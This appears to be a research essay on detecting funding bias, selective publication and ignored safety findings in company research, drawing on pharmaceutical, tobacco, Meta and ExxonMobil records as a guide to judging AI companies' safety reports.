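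### Missing lists and hidden funders in technology research

Technology research has no equivalent of the FDA's list. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a study in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several important accounts at once. The bans came during a surge in hate speech in 2020, and some of the fall might have happened anyway, because hate speech then declined on other platforms too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed. Without a list like the one Turner used to find that 23 of 74 trials were missing, nobody outside Facebook can tell how many other measures it tried before the bans.

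Researchers measuring a funding effect also have to know who funded each study. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field behind chatbots. They found that 28% of the papers, and more than a third of those from 2024, had at least one author with a company affiliation. Affiliations are easy to count because papers list them. Grants and past jobs are harder to find, and the field's main conferences had no mandatory conflict-of-interest statement.

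A study of social media research suggests that such counts can miss many industry ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors with ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It counted employment, funding or collaboration recent enough that the journal's rules required disclosure. At least one author had such a tie in 49% of the papers, but readers could identify a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

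The "nearly one-third" in the title of the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) is the difference between 49% and 20%. Joseph Bak-Coleman, the lead researcher, told *Science* that journals should audit the social media research they have published and issue corrections where authors broke the rules.

Even 49% may be too low. The researchers compared the public data with the CVs of academics who had edited these papers, and the public data included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

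Undisclosed ties would make a funding effect look smaller. Suppose that 76% of industry-tied studies favor the companies, compared with 60% of independent ones, and that ties are as common and as hidden as in this sample. An analyst who relied on disclosures would put 80 of every 100 papers in the independent group, though 29 of those 80 would have ties. About 66% of that mixed group would favor the companies, so a true ratio of 1.27 would appear as about 1.16. (This assumes that hidden ties have the same effect as disclosed ones.)

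### Topics and citations

Most research on technology companies' influence measures which subjects researchers study and how much attention their papers receive. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. With help from an AI model, they classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. They also searched the titles and abstracts of the full collection for words associated with risky uses. These counts credit each institution with a share of a paper according to its share of the authors:

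| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
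| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

Company labs published relatively little on misinformation, medicine and finance, and gave much less attention than universities to ethics and biased outputs. But their share of work on persuasion, flattery and addiction was close to their share of all generative AI research, even though those subjects could embarrass them. Their share of work on errors, which customers complain about, was higher than their share of all generative AI research. Overall, the risky subjects made up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers, so both gave them little attention.

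Some of these gaps have innocent explanations. Universities have medical schools, which probably explains part of the difference in medicine. The keyword search would also miss a paper on persuasion that used only the word "manipulation". Companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for universities.

Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, which is the biggest limitation for judging companies' safety findings. A company might test every model for persuasion before release without ever publishing a paper on it. The counts therefore describe what companies contribute to public research rather than what they know.

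The social media study found a similar pattern in research topics. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which tends to draw attention to users, and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. The researchers could not tell whether company money had changed scientists' interests or gone to scientists who already had those interests. In Holman and Bruner's model, the second would be enough to skew a field.

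In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and their colleagues compared citations, a measure of influence, for about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They identified funders from the papers' acknowledgments. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none.

Gnewuch and Ruas also report that industry-funded papers disproportionately cite other industry-funded papers. The effect is small, about two percentage points, and was larger for publicly funded papers citing each other and for unfunded papers citing each other. Funding also explains little of the variation in citation counts. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and interpret it as explaining 13.3% of the variation, but the share explained is usually calculated by squaring the correlation, which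 gives less than 2%.

Heavy citation is poor evidence that a company-funded finding is biased. Companies can attract citations by running experiments that universities can't afford and by releasing software and datasets that other researchers cite whenever they use them. If a finding is biased, however, heavy citation would make it more harmful because more people would rely on it.

None of this work measures whether company-funded research on AI safety reaches more reassuring results than independent research does, and a search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that does. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest that future work compare how the two groups present their findings, and the social media researchers also leave the comparison of findings for later. The small number of company papers may be a serious obstacle. The eight on misinformation are far short of 130, and they probably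 don't all address the same question.

### Other reasons for a difference

Even if someone collected enough studies of AI safety and found that company-funded ones were more often reassuring, that could be because the companies were testing safer systems.

Suppose competent researchers judge 80% of models with safeguards and 40% of models without them to be acceptably safe, regardless of who funds the study. Companies mostly test their finished products, so 80 of their 100 studies involve safeguards. Academics mostly test models they can download and modify, so only 30 of their 100 studies do. The companies would report 72 reassuring results and the academics 52, a ratio of 1.38. This is larger than Cochrane's ratio for results, even though nobody in the example is biased. Comparing only studies of models with safeguards would reduce the ratio to 1, but an analyst can do this only after noticing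 that safeguards matter and finding enough of these studies from both companies and academics.

Company researchers may also get different results because they have better access. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies have full records of how people use their models, what goes wrong and how the models score on internal tests. If a company's result differs from an outsider's, the company may be right. For example, an outsider with a limited budget might fail to get a model to do something dangerous that the company's staff could get it to do, which would make the independent study falsely reassuring. A funding effect shows that the two groups of studies disagree, but not which group is wrong.

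Turner's design avoids most of these problems because the patients and the data are the same in both versions. The closest equivalent for AI would be a registry in which companies describe each safety test before running it and later file the result. Researchers could then compare the filed results with the system cards, without having to find an independent study of the same model.

### Single reports and ignored reports

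A funding effect describes a group of studies and reveals little about any one of them. In an invented example, 76 of 100 sponsored studies have favorable results, compared with 60 of 100 independent ones. Even if sponsorship caused the entire difference, it would account for only 16 of the 76 favorable results, and the other 60, nearly four in five, would have been favorable anyway. Someone reading one reassuring system card has reason to trust it somewhat less, but can't tell from these figures whether its results would have been favorable without the company's funding.

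These comparisons cannot show whether a manager overrode a finding, because that decision comes after the study and changes neither its funder nor its result. If a company publishes an alarming finding and launches the product anyway, an analyst will still count the study as an unfavorable sponsored one. This makes the measured funding effect smaller, so a company that did this repeatedly would appear to have independent researchers.

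If the company instead hides the findings it overrides, it can create a funding effect without biasing any study. Suppose a company runs 100 sound studies, and 60 are reassuring and 40 alarming, the same proportions that independent researchers find. It publishes all of the reassuring studies and 19 of the alarming ones. Of the 79 published studies, 76% are reassuring, so the ratio is again about 1.27. A second company could reach the same 76% by biasing its methods and publishing everything. The two published records would look the same to an analyst, but the first company's managers would also have 21 unpublished alarming studies.

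## Internal documents set beside published research

A company's internal files can show whether it slanted its studies or hid sound ones. Outsiders usually see such files only after an employee leaks them or the company has to hand them over in a lawsuit, which is called *discovery*. Researchers can then compare a study's plan, the internal report of its results and the published paper. *Differences in Reporting of Analyses in Internal Company Documents*, which uses files from a lawsuit against the drug company Pfizer, treats these three documents as records of what the company planned, did and reported. If the internal report is accurate and the paper isn't, the company knew more than its readers did, but if the internal report is already wrong, the company's managers may have been misled too.

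### Gabapentin

The FDA approved gabapentin, which Pfizer sells as Neurontin, for epilepsy in 1993. Doctors could also prescribe it for migraine, bipolar disorder or various kinds of pain, but the company generally couldn't market it for those unapproved uses. It could, however, show doctors medical journal articles. Consumers and health insurers later sued Pfizer over its marketing, and that case made a large set of internal documents public in 2008.

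Vedula, Bero, Scherer and Dickersin used these documents in a 2009 paper that compared trial plans with published articles. According to Hugentobler's summary (2010), they had internal documents for 20 trials, of which journals had published 12. In 8 of those 12, the article's *primary outcome*, the measure researchers choose in advance to judge whether a treatment works, differed from the plan's. The plans for the published trials named 21 primary outcomes, of which the articles left out 6 and demoted 4 to secondary outcomes. Of the 28 primary outcomes in the articles, 12 were new.

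Switching outcomes can make a useless drug look effective. At the usual threshold, such a drug has a 2.5% chance of significantly beating a placebo on one outcome chosen in advance. If a company measures ten unrelated outcomes and reports whichever looks best, the chance rises to about 22%. Real outcomes overlap, so the true increase would be smaller. In the gabapentin files, no trial that failed on its planned primary outcome was published in full with that outcome unchanged. Five of the eight published trials that reported significant benefits had a changed primary outcome.

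These comparisons show that the articles changed, but not why. *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* (Vedula, Goldman and colleagues, 2012) looks for the reason in more than 20,000 pages of emails, memos and other papers. The company had written a "marketing assessment" for each unapproved use before running the trials. The July 1996 assessment for migraine recommended against seeking FDA approval because the patent would expire too soon. It recommended running trials for publication only, and publishing the results "if positive". The company made this plan before it had the trial data, so honest error can't explain it.

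An international trial tested gabapentin for nerve pain caused by diabetes. The internal report, dated February 2000, recorded no significant benefit on the primary outcome. Marketing staff wanted to hold the result back until they knew when two studies with better results would appear. A senior marketing manager wrote that marketing was "not interested at all in having this paper published because it is negative". The company submitted a manuscript in 2002. One journal rejected it, and reviewers there and at a second journal raised concerns about its methods and company bias. The result finally appeared in 2003 in a review that pooled five company trials and claimed an overall benefit. A medical writing firm had drafted the review to fit a list of key messages, and the published version didn't acknowledge the firm.

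Another email thread had the subject line "spinning Serpell". Serpell was the lead investigator of a trial. In the thread, someone asked how to make a comparison of five studies sound better than it looked on the graphs, since two of the five weakened the results. Vedula and colleagues found spin in the publications of 8 of the 12 trials they examined.

A company could therefore publish a biased finding from a trial and withhold another finding from the same trial in its files. Unlike the antidepressant trials that Turner and colleagues studied, the gabapentin trials weren't meant to support an application to the FDA, so the agency usually had only the published articles. The gabapentin files mostly concern whether the drug worked rather than whether it was safe, but a company could change the outcome of a safety test in the same way.

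In the letter *Reporting of Trials of Gabapentin* (Gordh, Jensen and Kalso, 2010), the investigators of a trial on nerve injuries denied introducing new primary outcomes. If they are right, the count falls only from 8 of 12 trials to 7. Pfizer objected more broadly that the 2009 paper grew out of a report for litigation and that one of the paper's authors was an expert witness for the plaintiffs (The Pharma Letter, *Pfizer disputes NEJM findings of skewing data on Neurontin*, 2009). That is a good reason to check the work, and anyone can, because the trial plans and articles are public. Pfizer had already paid $430 million in fines and penalties in 2004 for promoting the drug for unapproved uses.

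### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib was a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx until 2004, when the company withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck had also tested whether the drug could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, used documents from lawsuits against Merck to compare several counts of the deaths in two of these trials, known as 091 and 078:

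| Version | Trial 091, rofecoxib and placebo | Trial 078, rofecoxib and placebo | Both trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal analysis, April 2001 | 13 and 3 | 21 and 9 | 34 and 12 |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 14 and 8 | 15 and 9 | 29 and 17 |
| Deaths during or soon after treatment, journal articles of 2004 and 2005 | 9 and 2 | 24 and 15 | 33 and 17 |
| Kronmal's later analysis of the full data | | | 57 and 29 |

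The groups were almost the same size, so their death counts can be compared directly. In the internal analysis, patients assigned to rofecoxib died at about three times the rate of those assigned to placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.55 to 5.77. In the report to the FDA, the share of patients who died was about 1.7 times as high in the rofecoxib group as in the placebo group. Merck told the FDA that its review of the deaths did not identify a specific increased risk.

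The difference comes from the periods over which Merck counted deaths. Its statistician used an *intention-to-treat* analysis, which keeps patients in their assigned group even after they stop taking the drug. For the FDA, Merck used a shorter period in trial 078, leaving out deaths more than 14 days after treatment ended. This lowered the rofecoxib count by six and left the placebo count unchanged. In trial 091, Merck used a longer period that included the three months after the trial. This raised the rofecoxib count by one and the placebo count by five.

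A shorter period can be reasonable because it may detect harm better if a drug is dangerous only while people take it. But that doesn't explain why Merck used a longer period in the other trial. Both choices made the drug look safer, and the company already had an analysis that used a consistent method.

Even the milder figures concerned the FDA, which asked in December 2001 whether the boards overseeing the research knew about the extra deaths. Merck replied that the differences were small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". Merck had not informed the ethics boards at the study sites, and trial 078 had no independent safety monitoring board. But a month before the FDA's letter, Merck had circulated slides for an internal meeting. The slides combined three Alzheimer's trials and showed 2.56 times the risk of death in the intention-to-treat analysis (p = 0.001, far below the usual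 threshold of 0.05).

The journal articles came later. The 2004 article on trial 091 described the 11 deaths as unrelated to the drug. The 2005 article on trial 078 also listed 22 deaths after treatment had ended, 17 in the rofecoxib group and 5 in the placebo group. Neither article included a statistical test of the deaths, and both concluded that patients generally tolerated the drug well. A careful reader could have caught the spin in the 2005 article by adding the deaths during and after treatment, which total 41 on rofecoxib and 20 on placebo.

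Merck responded in April 2008 that it had given the FDA complete mortality data and that the allegation of misrepresentation was "just plain wrong". Psaty and Kronmal agree that the agency received the intention-to-treat data, but in 2003, without detailed analysis or comment. Merck also argued, as CBS News reported, that some deaths came from car accidents, poisonings and infections unrelated to the drug. This is a decent point, because part of the excess could have been chance. But in Kronmal's analysis, 21 patients on rofecoxib died of heart disease compared with 6 on placebo, and that difference was significant on its own. (Plaintiffs' lawyers had employed Kronmal as an expert witness, though he and Psaty say that they wrote the article without the lawyers' involvement or pay.)

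The files are strong evidence that Merck withheld a sound finding from patients, ethics boards and, for about two years, the FDA. They are weaker evidence of an override. Trial 078 continued for about two more years, during which another 20 patients died on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo. But Psaty and Kronmal don't identify an executive who received the April analysis and rejected advice to stop. Merck's researchers might have convinced themselves that the deaths were a coincidence. If so, the decision to continue came from a biased conclusion drawn from sound numbers.

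### The tobacco archives

The record is much clearer for cigarette companies because lawsuits, leaks and a 1998 settlement with US states opened millions of pages of their files. In a 1969 memo, an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind. By then the companies had privately accepted the link between smoking and lung cancer for about 15 years, while paying for research that avoided it.

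The bias was therefore mostly in the research the tobacco companies paid for and in what they told the public. Their executives didn't depend on that research, because they had sound findings, which they withheld while they kept selling cigarettes. Critics have drawn a similar contrast between ExxonMobil's internal climate projections and its public statements. But in the heart-drug case, many people inside and outside the companies believed the misleading research. An AI company's files could resemble either case, so finding that it funded convenient research wouldn't be enough to conclude that its managers knew the truth.

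### Meta's research on young users

The record on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, includes evidence of both failures. It comes from leaks, lawsuits and sworn testimony:

| Item | Stage | Failure it suggests | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of teenage Instagram users | Public statement | Withholding | Leaked research |
| Project Mercury | Result and public statement | Withholding, unless the study was unsound | Internal documents as plaintiffs describe them |
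| Research on children in virtual reality | Question, method and internal report | Bias | Sworn testimony and leaked documents |
| Cosmetic-surgery filters | Decision | Possible override | Internal messages in a state's complaint |
| Use of the "Take a Break" feature | Public statement | Withholding | Trial exhibit |

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied thousands of internal pages and gave them to regulators, Congress and the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021. The headline of one 2019 slide was that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook had not published the surveys behind the slide when Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told Congress earlier in 2021 that social apps could benefit mental health, which suggests that the company was withholding the findings.

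Facebook replied that the figure applied only to girls who already reported body image problems, and that on 11 of 12 issues, more of the struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. This is a fair criticism of the headline. The surveys also recorded what teenagers believed about Instagram's effects, which may differ from its actual effects. An internal slide can overstate a danger, so an outsider needs the underlying survey too.

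Project Mercury was a 2020 study in which people stopped using Facebook or Instagram. In a brief that became public in November 2025, lawyers for school districts suing Meta wrote that people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the brief, Meta then ended the study and attributed the result to negative media coverage, although some of its researchers argued that the effect was real. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

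Meta's objection could be correct. People who quit an app know they have quit, and those who have read that it is harmful may expect to feel better. The same problem affects the studies Meta ran with academics around the 2020 election. Whether Mercury is a withheld finding depends on how serious the problem was. A useful test is whether Meta would have abandoned the same method if people had felt worse without Facebook. Publishing the result with the objection would have let other researchers judge for themselves.

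The evidence about virtual reality concerns an earlier stage of research. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee that company lawyers had shaped and restricted research on harm to children using its headsets. Sattizahn also described an order to delete evidence from an interview in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother. If lawyers control which questions researchers ask and what they record, managers may never receive a finding to override. This looks like strategic ignorance, except that the researchers say they had already found signs of danger. Meta called the claims a false narrative built from selected documents, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since 2022.

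The decision about filters comes closest to an override. Instagram had temporarily banned camera effects that imitate cosmetic surgery. According to a complaint by the Massachusetts attorney general, unsealed in 2023, senior staff consulted outside experts and recommended keeping the ban because of the risk to teenage girls. Zuckerberg rejected the proposal in 2020, citing demand for the filters and a lack of data showing harm. Margaret Gould Stewart, a vice president, wrote back that she thought the decision was wrong. Meta has said it still prohibits filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery.

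This record clearly meets two of the four conditions for an override, because the warning reached Zuckerberg, and his advisers opposed lifting the ban. The other two are disputable. The experts' opinion was more than general unease, but it wasn't a measurement of how the filters affected anyone. Zuckerberg also gave a reason at the time, and it addressed the evidence. The case for an override would be much stronger if Meta had measured the harm and he had ignored the result. But Meta could have run such a study before lifting the ban, so it was partly responsible for the lack of data.

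### How the cases against Meta ended

Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from predators. A day later, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a woman who had used social media compulsively as a child, with Meta to pay 70% and Google the rest. The Los Angeles jurors concluded that the companies had deliberately built addictive products and that executives knew it. Both companies said they would appeal, and Meta said that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

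Some of the documents in that trial had little to do with safety research. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) quotes one on the need to attract "tweens" to "win big with teens". According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps, even though Instagram's minimum age was 13. These documents may help explain why Meta would want reassuring research, but they don't show that it biased a study or ignored one.

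The states' federal trial in August produced more relevant evidence. According to the National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*, former engineering director Arturo Béjar testified that internal research found young users having harmful experiences far more often than Meta disclosed. Lawyers also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about his public promotion of "Take a Break", a feature that reminds users to pause. An internal document showed that 1.8% of teenagers used it. The figure is useful because it takes little interpretation to see how it contrasts with Meta's public praise for the feature.

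Meta settled during the second week of that trial, before Zuckerberg was expected to testify, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion in a settlement with 52 attorneys general. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The payments run over ten years, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), and the terms include a ban on cosmetic-surgery filters for minors. So Meta agreed to a version of the policy Zuckerberg had rejected in 2020, though a company may accept such a term to end a lawsuit without agreeing that the filters cause harm.

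By the end of October, two more teenagers had settled with Meta just before or during jury selection for a second trial in Los Angeles. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) also reports that a New Mexico judge had ordered Meta to pay a $25 billion penalty, after a jury found that the company had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech. Meta said it would appeal.

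None of these outcomes establishes what happened to Project Mercury or the virtual reality research. A jury can decide whether a company is liable without ruling on each document, and a settlement decides even less. The August agreement requires an independent auditor with wide access to Meta's information and a right to communicate with the attorneys general. That auditor could examine later studies in full instead of relying on excerpts chosen by lawyers.

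### What courts have disclosed about AI companies

The largest public trial of an AI company so far has added little to what is known about safety findings. Elon Musk sued OpenAI, which he had cofounded, alleging that Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, had betrayed its purpose as a nonprofit. The trial began in Oakland in April 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The ruling therefore doesn't establish whether his allegations were true.

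The exhibits and testimony remain available as evidence whatever the verdict. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), the parties produced hundreds of pieces of evidence, including emails, text messages and diary entries. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had made clear that she did not want the trial to become a debate about the dangers of AI, so the lawyers had less reason to present safety tests.

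The testimony that drew the most attention was about Altman's honesty. Former board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley testified that there had been concerns about his truthfulness. Musk's lawyers also questioned Altman about a statement by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who had said he told one person one thing and another the opposite. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that Altman repeatedly said he hadn't seen such testimony, and that when asked whether he was honest, he first said "I believe so" and then changed his answer to yes.

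If Altman misled his colleagues, that would matter for safety, because a board can't act on a finding that someone has misdescribed to it. But general testimony about a person's honesty doesn't show that any specific finding was overridden. Musk also owned a competing AI company, which gave him a reason to make OpenAI look bad.

Allegations in other lawsuits are more specific but less established. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that the company compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to launch before Google. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. A complaint is one side's account, and a judge who lets a case proceed hasn't decided that its claims are true. Even if the allegation about testing is correct, a rushed test is primarily evidence of bias at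 the method stage. It would become evidence of an override if the files also showed that safety staff had reported a specific danger or advised against launching until they finished testing.

### Who chooses the documents

The gabapentin case is stronger than most of the Meta record, partly because the researchers could compare a defined set of trials with the published reports of those trials. They counted the trials that looked fine as well as those that didn't. That kind of comparison isn't possible when a leaker or a lawyer picks the ten worst emails from a million.

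Large companies produce many messages, and some will sound incriminating even if managers behave well. Suppose a well-run company has 2,000 employees, each with a 0.2% chance of writing something in a given year that sounds like an admission of guilt. The chance that at least one of them does is about 98%. At a badly run company it might be nearly 100%, so the likelihood ratio for finding one such message is close to 1. A dated analysis with a named recipient is much better evidence, because few people write one as a joke or in a moment of frustration.

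Complete files can still leave the cause uncertain. Vedula and colleagues say that they saw only what the legal process produced, and that they can't be sure the emails caused the bias in the articles. They also found that papers with significant results generally appeared in journals with larger circulations. Editors contributed to this pattern too, so it isn't clear evidence that the company was promoting its successes. One of the trials went first to the *BMJ*, whose reviewers worried about the company's role, and ended up in a much smaller journal.

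Settlements also tend to keep courts from learning how decisions were made. Meta's shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other current and former leaders after news broke in 2018 that the firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained millions of Facebook users' data without their consent. The case went to trial in 2025, but the parties settled before the second day. tportal's *Facebook je zloupotrijebio podatke milijuna korisnika* quotes law professor Ann Lipton as saying that a key question at trial would have been how Facebook approved the disputed decisions, and that the settlement kept the answer from the public. A research report may stay in a company's files for decades, but the person who read it and went ahead anyway may be the only one who knows why.

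Companies that expect lawsuits can also write less down. In 2023, a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats during a lawsuit over its app store. The chats disappeared after 24 hours by default. The documents that Meta's former researchers gave Congress include legal advice to describe sensitive findings in vaguer terms, or to involve lawyers so that the work might stay confidential. Such advice can be reasonable, since opposing lawyers do quote careless phrases out of context, but it makes the absence of damaging documents less reassuring.

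In an earlier example, files opened by a court had a 90% chance of containing a memo expressing private alarm if findings were overridden and a 15% chance if they were biased, so finding no memo cut the probability of override from 50% to about 11%. If fear of discovery reduced those chances to 40% and 10%, finding no memo would cut the probability of override only from 50% to 40%.

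## Safety reports set beside public claims

Companies publish both technical papers and advertisements, so outsiders can compare the two without a leak or a lawsuit. If the technical work is sound but the advertisements contradict it, the research probably wasn't the problem. The best-designed comparison concerns the oil company ExxonMobil and global warming.

### ExxonMobil's papers and advertisements

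In 2015, journalists found internal memos showing that Exxon's scientists had studied global warming since the late 1970s. ExxonMobil replied that its critics had cherry-picked statements, and challenged people to read all the documents. Supran and Oreskes (2017) took up the challenge in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. They compared 187 documents, including internal memos, scientific papers and "advertorials", paid advertisements styled as opinion pieces, which ran in the *New York Times* between 1989 and 2004.

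They coded the documents in three steps:

1. They marked passages that acknowledged or doubted that humans are warming the planet. A paper that simply assumed that emissions cause warming counted as acknowledging it.
2. They excused doubt that was reasonable at the time. Until 1990, a document could doubt that the planet was warming, and until 1995 it could doubt that humans were the cause. Those are the years when the UN's climate science panel first reached each conclusion.
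3. They gave each document an overall position.

| Type of document | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming | Expressed only unreasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 47 of 72 | 39 (83%) | 1 (2%) |
| Internal documents | 20 of 32 | 16 (80%) | 1 at most |
| Other publications, such as speeches | 35 of 47 | 23 (66%) | 6 (17%) |
| Advertorials | 26 of 36 | 3 (12%) | 21 (81%) |

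The 80% for internal documents depends heavily on the second step. Without it, only 3 of 18 internal documents purely acknowledge human-caused warming, while 11 both acknowledge and doubt it. A typical 1982 briefing estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1°C, but also reported no clear evidence yet that warming had begun. That was a fair summary of the science in 1982. The advertorials repeated only the doubts, years later, when the science was firmer.

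The gap in time weakens the comparison, because nearly all the internal documents are from before 1990. The scientific papers are a better match for the advertorials, because in the late 1990s and early 2000s the company's scientists acknowledged human-caused warming in journals while its advertorials cast doubt on it.

### The company's objections

Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, made the company's main published criticism of the study in *Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020). Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, and Swarup argued that the study had used Mobil's advertorials to make Exxon look inconsistent, according to InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* (2020). He also objected that the study covered only a tiny share of the advertorials, taken from a collection that Greenpeace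 had compiled.

The objection about separate companies is serious, because if Exxon's scientists understood global warming and Mobil's advertisers didn't, neither company contradicted itself. *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) answers it with a 1983 Mobil report. The report described how burning fossil fuels could raise temperatures and flood coastal cities, and warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. Mobil also helped write a 1995 industry-group primer that rejected the arguments of climate contrarians. Two years later, a Mobil advertorial claimed that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play". So Mobil's own record contains the contradiction, although there is much less evidence of it than in Exxon's.

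To address the complaint about sampling, Supran and Oreskes searched for more advertisements and examined 1,448 in an addendum to their study. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 28 (72%) expressed doubt and 8 (21%) acknowledged human-caused warming. The share expressing doubt was nine percentage points lower than in the original study, but the contrast with the scientific papers remained.

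Another criticism, which is harder to dismiss, came from Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor ExxonMobil hired to review the study. According to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*, she objected that the people coding the documents should not have known what the study was trying to find out. The researchers coded the documents themselves, and Oreskes had tweeted in 2015 that of course Exxon had misled the public.

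In their reply, Supran and Oreskes point out that ExxonMobil paid for the review and that no peer-reviewed journal had published it, but they don't answer this criticism. To check their coding, they had each coded the same 36 documents and agreed on 93% of the passages, but two people who share an opinion may make the same mistakes. Blind coders would be better, and anyone could recruit some, because the quotations behind each judgment are public. Blind coders might classify a few borderline documents differently, but it's hard to see how they could read many of the advertorials as acknowledging human-caused warming.

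### Scoring the projections

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), a later study by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, depends much less on how people interpret language. It covers all 16 known projections of global temperature that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003, in seven internal memos and five scientific papers. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, often with academics, and had taken the other four from outside research.

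They compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, using both warming per decade and warming relative to the extra heat trapped by greenhouse gases. They used the second measure because a good climate model can still miss if it is given the wrong guess about future emissions. A projection passed if uncertainty could explain the difference between it and the observations.

Of the 16 projections, 10 passed the comparison on warming per decade and 12 passed the one on warming relative to trapped heat. Some of the 16 were high and low versions of the same forecast. Grouping these together left 12 sets of projections, of which 10 passed the first comparison and 9 the second. The study's headline range of 63% to 83% comes from these counts.

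A vague projection can pass such a test more easily than a precise one, so the researchers also calculated a *skill score*, which compares a projection's error with the error from assuming no warming at all. For example, if a model predicts 0.26°C of warming per decade and the planet warms by 0.20°C, the model's error is 0.06°C. The error from assuming no warming is 0.20°C. The model's error is 30% as large, so its skill score is 70%. ExxonMobil's projections averaged 67%, and those its own scientists modeled averaged 72% to 75%, depending on the comparison. The projections that NASA's James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored 38% to 66% on warming per decade.

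These results are strong evidence against biased findings. An oil company's interests would push its scientists toward predicting too little warming, but their average of 0.20°C per decade matched that of independent researchers, within the uncertainty. Their errors were also in both directions. Of the six projections that failed on warming per decade, four were too low and two were too high. All three sets that failed the other comparison predicted too much warming.

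Exxon's agreement with independent researchers matters more than the accuracy of its forecasts for judging what managers knew. A manager in 1982 could have compared Exxon's estimates with everyone else's, but could not have checked them against the temperature in 2019. The 1982 briefing circulated widely among Exxon's managers, but in 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that people lacked "sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions".

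The failure therefore occurred mostly in public statements. ExxonMobil's scientists published much of their work in journals, as the company often points out, so the case doesn't neatly fit the definition of a withheld finding. It is closer to publishing the truth where few people would read it and advertising the opposite. The comparison covers only what the company wrote, so it can't show whether managers overrode the findings in their business decisions.

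It also doesn't rule out bias in the choice of questions. Only 10 of the company's 72 peer-reviewed papers discussed the possible effects of warming. Most of the rest were about scientific methods and ways to reduce emissions. Scientists can forecast temperatures very well even if their company would prefer that they not study effects such as floods.

### Test results and the conclusions drawn from them

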